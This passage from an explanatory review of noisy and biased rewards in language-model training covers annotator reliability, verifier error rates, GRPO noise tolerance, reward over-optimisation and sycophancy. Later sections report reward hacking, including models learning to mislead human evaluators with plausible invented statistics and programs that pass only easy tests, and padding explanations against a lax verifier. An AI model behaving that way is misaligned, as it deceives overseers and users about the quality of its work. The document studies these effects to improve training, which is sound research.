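3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more influence to annotators with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the questions are balanced and each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. An annotator's *edge* is twice her accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives an edge of 0 and perfect accuracy gives an edge of 1. For any two annotators, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their edges.

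Suppose Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cal 58%, and Ben and Cal 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ann's edge squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which makes her edge 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit equally well, so one has to assume that the annotators are mostly better than guessing.)

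Weighting the votes by these estimates improves the combined verdict. A simple majority of the three is right 87.6% of the time. If Ann says "yes" and the others say "no", her vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes" and theirs together give 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 for "no", which leaves 1.5 to 1 for "yes". The weighted verdict therefore always follows Ann and is right 90% of the time.

The method fails badly when annotators share a misconception. Suppose Ben and Cal learned from the same faulty guide and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Ann is still right 90% of the time, so she agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. The formula now estimates Ben and Cal's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 58%, ranking the best annotator last, because it assumes that Ben and Cal make errors independently.

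The method also works only if each question has a true answer. On matters of taste, it treats annotators in the minority as inaccurate, even when their disagreement is the information the developer wanted.

### Whether a preference was there to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' votes express preferences at all before combining them. They draw on survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Like survey respondents, annotators usually have to answer even if they have no view.

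They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples in which one PRISM participant rated the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale:

| Kind of response | Example and ratings | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question |
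| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political opinion: 63, 85 | Use for training |

Some tests of annotator reliability ask for the same judgement under different conditions. The *time* test repeats an item in a later session. The *framing* test rewords it without changing its meaning. The *order* test swaps the positions of two answers. After a swap, an annotator who guesses at random will choose the same answer about half the time, while one who always clicks on the left will never do so. Another test checks whether an annotator's judgements on related items are coherent.

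The experiments cover time and framing. For time, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of similar PRISM prompts, each pair rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, and found 136 such pairs (19.9%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool gave 54.9%. Neither figure is a clean measure of instability, because people may reasonably give different scores to different responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response.

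When the researchers also required the same model, 44 cases remained. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. The labels also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. Inconsistent ratings of such content matter little for training unless the same instability affects harder prompts.

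The framing test comes closer to such prompts. It used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests supposedly meant the same thing, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, only one version included the words "without exploiting them", even though safety language makes a request less harmful under the researchers' own criteria.

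In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty crowd workers chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus but, after the swap, praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its accuracy.

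This is strong evidence that a written reason doesn't show that the choice was firm. It is weaker evidence that no preference existed, since participants chose before the swap and might have chosen the same way again with both answers in view. AI judges had a similar weakness. Nine of 15 models almost always objected when told that they had chosen the other answer, but some relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see that reasoning and 51.7% of the time when it couldn't.

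### Giving inconsistent annotators less weight

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining an annotator's test results into a reliability score and using it to weight her part of the reward model's loss. In the simplest version, someone who repeats 90% of her choices gets a weight of 0.9 and someone who repeats 60% gets 0.6. This gives too much weight to annotators who guess, since they repeat about half their choices and would get 0.5. The researchers also allow other formulas, including one that excludes people below a threshold.

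Measuring annotators' consistency isn't very expensive. One paper estimates that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But with 20 repeats, the margin of error on a consistency score of 70% is about 20 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to spot someone who answers easy items at random, but not to set individual weights precisely.

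A more serious objection is that this weighting may discount annotators because they were given hard cases. Suppose two equally careful annotators each repeat 95% of their choices on easy pairs and 65% on hard ones. If the first is given 80% easy pairs and the second 80% hard pairs, they score 89% and 71% overall. The developer would then give less weight to all of the second annotator's judgements, including those on easy pairs.

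The researchers' own analysis of PluriHarms supports this objection. In their statistical model, topic differences accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as annotator differences. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it. A weight assigned to each annotator therefore mostly reflects which topics they judged, unless everyone judges the same mix.

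Their measure of inconsistency in that analysis also penalises annotators for distinguishing between requests on the same topic. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a topic with the spread expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. An annotator who rates a request for self-harm methods differently from a request for help avoiding them will therefore look less consistent than one who gives every request about self-harm a 95. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

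Giving them more weight would make the resulting model stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But using only the inconsistent half also changed the verdict for 11 prompts, compared with 17 for the consistent half, so part of the effect may come from using a smaller pool.

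An annotator can also be consistent while following a bad rule. One who always prefers the longer answer passes the time and order tests perfectly and would receive full weight. The researchers acknowledge that consistent annotators may be applying the wrong criterion, that filtering can discard valid judgements, and that nobody has yet shown that their proposal improves reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a related attempt to leave out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help.

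One alternative is to weight comparisons instead of people. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to a comparison when both answers appear reliable, judged partly by how probable or typical each answer is for the model that wrote it. This raised the scores GPT-4o gave by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 compared with ordinary training. The method avoids penalising an annotator for her other judgements, but it may still give less weight to hard cases, where models' answers tend to vary.

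Developers could learn more from repeated questions by giving every annotator the same mix of easy and hard pairs. Random answers on the easy pairs would be a good reason to exclude an annotator. On a hard pair, an annotator who chooses A three times out of five could contribute a label of 0.6, which would record her uncertainty without reducing the weight of her labels on other pairs.

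## Random errors in the reward and how much training tolerates

A verifier that runs tests or compares an answer with a reference usually can't record doubt. It gives a 1 or a 0, so each mistake turns a fail into a pass or a pass into a fail. Two rates describe how often this happens:

- The *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of wrong answers that pass.
- The *false-negative rate*, b, is the share of correct answers that fail.

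*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. It also cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas b is the share of correct answers that are rejected, so the two can differ widely. If the checker never passes a wrong answer, 38% corresponds to a b of 61% when half of all answers are correct and 15% when 80% are.

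If the errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance a of passing, and every correct answer has the same chance b of failing. When passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 1 − b for correct answers and a for wrong ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7, compared with 1 if there were no errors. Correct answers have the higher average reward as long as a + b is less than 1.

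Training can favour correct answers on average even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a weak policy gets 50 of 1,000 answers right, the verifier passes 40 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so about 70% of the passes are mistakes. Training still favours correct answers because each one is eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

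### Why random flips weaken the signal without reversing it

The simplest case to work out is a fault that flips every verdict in a GRPO group together. Take the group of four answers with marks of 1, 0, 0 and 1, whose advantages were +1, −1, −1 and +1. After a flip, the marks are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. The same thing happens in any group, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses every answer's distance from the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If A is the correct advantage and a flip happens with probability p, then:

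expected advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

If each binary reward is flipped with probability p, 60% of the reward signal is left at p = 0.2, 20% at p = 0.4, and none at p = 0.5. Above 0.5, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) derives this formula by assuming that the answers in the group are fixed and that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on their content. It also assumes that every reward in the group can flip, with no separate penalty that stays unchanged. The formula leaves out *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of answers can change the policy.

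Clipping matters because it treats rises and falls differently. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once that probability reaches 1.28 times its old value, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down below 0.8 times. If a token's probability has already risen by half, a correct verdict that favours the token has no further effect, but a flipped verdict still pushes the probability down, so the two no longer offset each other as they do in the formula. The formula is exact for the first update after sampling, when no probability has moved yet.

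Losing 40% of the expected advantage may slow the policy's learning by less than 40%, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. This can partly offset the weaker signal.

Many real verifiers err independently on each answer. If each verdict in the example flips with probability 0.2, the expected advantage of a correct answer is 0.63, close to the 0.6 for whole-group flips. When all four answers in a group are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all a 0, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. With independent flips, there is a 59% chance that some of the four pass and others fail, and training then favours some equally good answers over others. These false differences cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. They also become more common as the policy improves, because more groups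 consist entirely of correct answers.

The two error rates therefore don't determine the training signal the policy receives. Plesner and colleagues tried a design with two random draws per group, one that turned every fail into a pass and one that turned every pass into a fail. With both probabilities at 0.2, this design leaves 64% of groups intact, reverses the marks in 4% and gives every answer in the other 32% the same mark. The expected advantage is again 60% of the correct one, but far fewer groups have their marks reversed. Swapping the two probabilities changes nothing in this design, so their 25 runs at different rates can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

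### Correcting the reward for known error rates

The average observed reward is a + (1 − a − b) × true reward. Cai and colleagues solve this for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 = −0.143 for a fail. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The correction recovers the true rewards on average, though any single reward can still be wrong.

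Dividing by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the two error rates, also magnifies the noise. The gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 1.43 when a + b is 0.3, and to 10 when it is 0.9. Overestimating the error rates makes the divisor too small, which lowered the policy's scores in tests by Cai and colleagues.

Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the four marks of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become +1, −1, −1 and +1 whether or not they are first corrected to 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 and 1.286. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division. By default, they subtract from each corrected reward the average of the others in its group.

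That subtraction removes a, so the correction is reduced to a multiplication by 1.43. The corrected runs therefore differ from ordinary GRPO mainly in how they scale rewards. None of the five versions that Cai and colleagues compare uses the new scaling without the correction, so it isn't clear which of the two produced the improvement.

Their second method uses only b. It multiplies the update for a passing answer by b and the update for a failing answer by b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The multiplier then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Training improves the policy by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

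Cai and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with random errors at these rates. Both correction methods beat uncorrected training on average across six mathematics benchmarks and came close to training with error-free rewards. The damage from uncorrected errors was clearest outside mathematics. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 60.7% to 50.0% after uncorrected training, but scored 60.8% and 61.3% with the two corrections. A 30% weaker signal is unlikely to explain a loss of more than 10 points, so the uncorrected run may have become unstable for some other reason.

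The methods also helped when the errors weren't purely random. In one test, 20% of wrong answers were marked correct regardless of format, while the share of correct answers marked wrong was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections.

A developer rarely knows b in advance. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by having a small language model recheck a random 10% of rejected answers. Suppose the checker passes 100 answers and rejects 900, and the language model rechecks 90 of the rejected answers and finds 3 correct. Then about 30 of the 900 were probably correct, so the checker rejected about 30 of 130 correct answers, and b is about 23%. The estimate assumes that the checker never passes a wrong answer and that the language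 model is right. With real checker errors, this approach improved average scores on four models by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with using the checker alone.

### An experiment with flipped test results

Plesner and two colleagues at the company Handshake AI measured how much noise training tolerates without any correction. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from a dataset called MBPP, with three tests per problem and 16 answers per group. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that the training program would flip every test result in the group. The researchers then scored the policies on 90 other problems, using the real test results.

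They repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the sampled answers and the flips. The table gives the average score at two late points in training that were the same for every run:

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
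| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The untrained model scored 0.487. At error rates up to 30%, the losses were small, although the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points. These intervals reflect only the variation between runs, not the added uncertainty from using only 90 problems. At 40%, the score fell sharply. At 50%, the runs differed so much that the interval includes impossible scores.

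The formula helps explain this pattern. Flipping 30% of groups leaves 40% of the expected advantage, which was apparently enough for the policy to learn nearly as much as it would have from clean rewards in the same number of steps. Flipping 40% leaves only 20% of the advantage. The policy trained with that much noise still solved as many problems as the one trained on clean rewards when given 16 attempts at each (89.4% for both), but its best single-attempt result was 75.6%, compared with 81.4%. The noise seems to have made it less reliable on problems it was able to solve.

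The flips didn't affect the penalty for leaving out the code block, so every policy could learn to include one from an accurate signal. Early answers often ran out of space, and the researchers couldn't separate learning to finish an answer from learning to program.

Flipping whole groups is also a milder kind of noise than flipping results individually. Qwen3's best score was 0.880 with 30% of groups flipped, but only 0.864 when 10% of answers had their results flipped individually and 0.854 when 10% of single test results were flipped. The individual flips had only two runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference at 10%. A developer whose verifier makes independent mistakes therefore shouldn't count on training tolerating a 30% error rate.

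Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model verifiers, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score on the real tests was 0.900 when those tests supplied the reward, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller verifier, the score on the real tests peaked early and then fell, while the rewards from the verifier kept rising.

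Each verifier had only one run, so the 0.871 might have been somewhat different in another. The smaller verifier's failure is harder to attribute to chance. Both verifiers passed more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one passed were wrong, though that share also depends on how good each policy was. These mistakes probably depended on features of the code, and the flip experiments don't show how much of that kind of error training tolerates.

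A small check outside programming gave little information. On GPQA Diamond, the same model rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. Each setting was run only once, and clean rewards added only six points, so errors in the reward had little improvement to reduce.

### Whether models learn from wrong rewards

If a coin toss decides the reward for each answer, every expected advantage is zero, and if the reward is inverted to pass only wrong answers, every advantage has the wrong sign. Neither reward contains information that could make a model better at mathematics.

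In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate even with random or incorrect rewards, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds that such rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones. In a rebuttal, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argued that noise does hurt performance, according to Plesner and colleagues.

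These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a random reward can raise a score above the untrained model's while a correct reward raises it further. They do conflict where random rewards appear to match correct ones, because the reward's accuracy would then make no difference.

One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training on spurious rewards activates memorised shortcuts. It treats questions that the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, then looks for the parts of the network responsible. This method assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain, since a model can also start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

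Another explanation is clipping, which the (1 − 2p) formula leaves out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, making the model more consistent raises its score without teaching it anything new. The researchers believe their training data doesn't overlap with the data behind Qwen2.5-Math. Each explanation could be true for different models or benchmarks.

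Rahman and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on how the starting model affects the result. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct reference answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Unlike with random flips, training then rewards the same mistake every time a problem appears, and the model already tends to make that mistake.

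With up to 30% of the references wrong, most results stayed close to those with clean rewards. Beyond that, the models differed:

| Model and subject | Effect of wrong references |
|---|---|
| Qwen on mathematics and science | Kept its gains with up to 70% wrong |
| Qwen on graph puzzles | Got worse at 50% and above |
| Llama on mathematics and science | Got worse at 50% and above |

The group-flip formula, under which 70% errors would reverse the signal, doesn't apply here because a wrong reference rewards one particular mistake and fails every other wrong answer. A plausible reason for Qwen's tolerance is that the mistakes differ from problem to problem, while the correct references all reward the same sound methods. Llama learned the mistakes as well. On mathematics, its training rewards were almost the same however many references were wrong, which suggests that it memorised whatever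 answer earned the reward.

Qwen also failed on graph puzzles, so the brand of model alone doesn't explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to what a model learned before reinforcement learning, and they tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 solutions with the reasoning written out. With 70% of the references wrong, this version improved, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

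They conclude that training on written reasoning is necessary and that the extra mathematical text strengthens its effect. When the references are wrong, however, the text seems to matter more than the reasoning. Written reasoning alone produced no meaningful improvement, whereas the text produced a modest improvement even when the worked solutions contained no reasoning.

An experiment's apparent result can therefore depend on the base model. Testing only Qwen on mathematics might suggest that reward accuracy hardly matters, while the same test on Llama would suggest the opposite. Training another copy of the model on random rewards helps separate the reward's contribution from abilities the model already had.

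In an invented example, a model scores 40% before training, 55% after training on random rewards, 62% after noisy rewards and 65% after clean ones. Compared with the untrained model, noisy rewards produce 22 of the 25 points gained with clean rewards, or 88%. Compared with the copy trained on random rewards, they produce 7 of 10 points, or 70%.

The runs by Plesner and colleagues with 50% flips come close to this control. Their late scores averaged 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, so the improvement on programming problems depended on accurate test results. Their best scores averaged 0.599, possibly because the policy learned from the penalty for missing code, which was not flipped.

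### A noisy reward against one that measures the wrong thing

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared a reward with random errors to one that never checked the answer. He trained OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward came from an exact checker, another flipped that checker's verdict 10% of the time, and the last gave a 1 to any response with the required answer tags. Hou tested every policy with the exact checker on 1,319 questions:

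| Training reward | Accuracy in each run | Share of the exact checker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | |
| Exact checker | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format only | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

The flipped verdicts caused no measurable loss, although the exact checker had only one run, so the percentages are rough. In a separate comparison on other questions, training with 30% of verdicts flipped still achieved 61% and 83% of the gain.

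GRPO normalises the rewards each group actually receives, not their averages, so Hou can't be right that normalisation exactly removes the average effect of the flips. In the four-answer example, independent flips reduced the expected advantage to 0.63 even after normalisation. Adam's rescaling and the averaging of errors over many groups better explain the small loss.

Averaging can't fix the format reward, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the arithmetic is right. By the end, the policy used the required format in 97% of its responses, so its reward was nearly perfect while about three quarters of its answers were wrong. But the untrained model had already produced well-formed responses about 94% of the time, so the policy had little left to learn from this reward. The experiment is a better example of a reward that doesn't measure the task than of one that makes a policy worse.

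Random errors do much more damage when a verifier picks a single answer than when it supplies training rewards. Hou had the untrained model answer 512 questions 32 times each and used the same verifiers to pick one response per question. The exact checker reached 77.2%, the checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped reached 53.1%, and the format check reached 21.3%, about the same as picking at random. If only 3 of 32 answers are correct, the checker with 10% flips passes about 2.7 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right about half the time. Training can average out these mistakes over many verdicts, but a user receives only the one selected answer.

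## Systematic errors and how a model learns them

Two judges mark the same 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and each gives the wrong verdict on 100. Judge A's mistakes fall at random. Judge B passes every answer that sounds confident and is right about all the others. Of the 500 wrong answers, 100 sound confident, so B is also wrong 10% of the time. The average rewards show the difference:

| Answer | Reward from A | Reward from B |
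|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wrong, sounds confident | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrong, sounds unsure | 0.1 | 0 |

A policy that adopts a confident tone gains nothing from judge A, but gains a full point from judge B on a wrong answer. If a GRPO group consists of four wrong answers and only one sounds confident, B's marks give that answer an advantage of +1.73. Judge A may also pass one of the four by mistake, but the tone of the answers it wrongly passes varies, so these updates cancel out over many groups. B's mistakes all push the policy towards sounding confident. An error that recurs with some feature of the output, as B's does, is *systematic*.

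If training makes every answer sound confident without making any more accurate, B passes all 1,000 and is wrong about 500. B's error rate rises from 10% to 50%, although B judges exactly as before. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of a systematic error's effect during training.

Some systematic errors do no harm. The checker that rejected 12/36 because the reference answer was 1/3 made the same mistake every time, but a policy can avoid it by simplifying its fractions.

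### The argument that approval can rise without quality

The concern about systematic errors rests on a short argument:

1. The reward depends on what the supervisor perceives.
2. Some wrong outputs look better to the supervisor than right ones.
3. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more common, so it finds these wrong outputs.
4. Training can therefore raise approval without raising quality.

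The first premise is true almost by definition, because a reward can't reflect a fact that no person or program has checked. A developer can, however, let the supervisor perceive more by supplying a reference text or a longer deadline.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and a weaker one would still support part of the argument. Judge B scores confident wrong answers the same as correct ones. If training only removed the answers that B fails, 500 of the remaining 600 would be correct, so the share of correct answers would rise from 50% to 83%. It would then stop rising, because B's rewards would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Training would lower the share only if the supervisor preferred some wrong answers to right ones, or if wrong answers were easier for the policy to produce.

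The third premise holds only if the policy produces such outputs at least occasionally, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The conclusion is only that approval *can* rise alone. Experiments are needed to determine how often it does and by how much.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Answers that flatter people or agree with them are an obvious candidate for the second premise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the finding that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, and cites other studies that found the same for assertive and long-winded answers. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that such approval can affect a finished product.

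A mild preference for agreement can become a strong one when a reward model learns from it. In an invented dataset, each prompt states a user's belief, which is right 80% of the time, and evaluators choose between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. When the user is right, the evaluators always choose agreement. When the user is wrong, the evaluators choose the correct answer 60% of the time and the sycophantic one 40%, so only 8% of their choices overall are wrong.

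A reward model that always prefers agreement matches 88% of the evaluators' choices. One that prefers the correct answer would match 92%, but a model that can identify the correct answer only 90% of the time would match 83.6%. Fitting the data therefore favours the agreement rule, even though it picks the wrong answer on 20% of prompts, compared with 8% for the evaluators. A real reward model would probably mix the two rules, but correctness, unlike agreement, often isn't visible in the text.

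### Over-optimisation against a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation by comparing the *proxy reward* used in training with a more trusted *gold reward*. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to provide the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

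With enough optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: gold = d(α − γd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − γ ln d)

Here α is the early gain and γ is the rate at which the proxy's faults reduce it. (The original paper writes β for γ.) With invented values of α = 1 and γ = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

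Random error doesn't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average. The share of the proxy's gain that is real is

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of the gain in proxy score is real. If the variances are equal, half of it is. The real share is never negative, so the gold score should lag behind the proxy but not decline. This may not hold if the noise includes rare, enormous errors, but Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failures mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a proxy may learn from moderately long answers that longer is better, and apply that rule to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

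The experiment used older models, from the GPT-3 generation. Its labels recorded the gold model's choices without error, so all the over-optimisation came from the reward models. The design leaves out another source of over-optimisation, a supervisor whose own judgement can be fooled.

### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

In a study with human participants, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

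The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Correct verdicts earned more money. The table compares their judgements of outputs from before and after reinforcement learning:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
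|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Several checks support the finding. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems. Evaluators didn't know which model had written an output, and they put at least as much effort into evaluating the outputs from after training. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement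 learning in general.

After training, the Llama model's invented statistics looked more plausible and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one example, a program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

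The programming result is partly due to the experimental setup, since the researchers designed the reward to resemble what evaluators check. Still, the habit carried over to tests that played no part in training. The models were small, and evaluators with an afternoon for each program would presumably catch more errors. But a developer who spot-checks outputs for a few minutes is in much the same position as these evaluators. An automatic detector did little better than guessing here, though it was nearly perfect at spotting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

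### Training against degraded verifiers

Wen's answer key covered whether an answer was right, but not whether the argument for it was sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can score the reasons exactly. An access-control rule allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy model explains a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

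A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

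One degraded verifier checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the verifier does not penalise padding. If three features determine the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others, the verifier gives it full marks. The explanation's precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is only 0.55.

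The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every output without affecting training. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier used in training | True reward at the end | Features cited, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
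| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| AI judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Exact, but misreads 5% of features | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Exact, but misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Exact, but misreads 30% of features | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |

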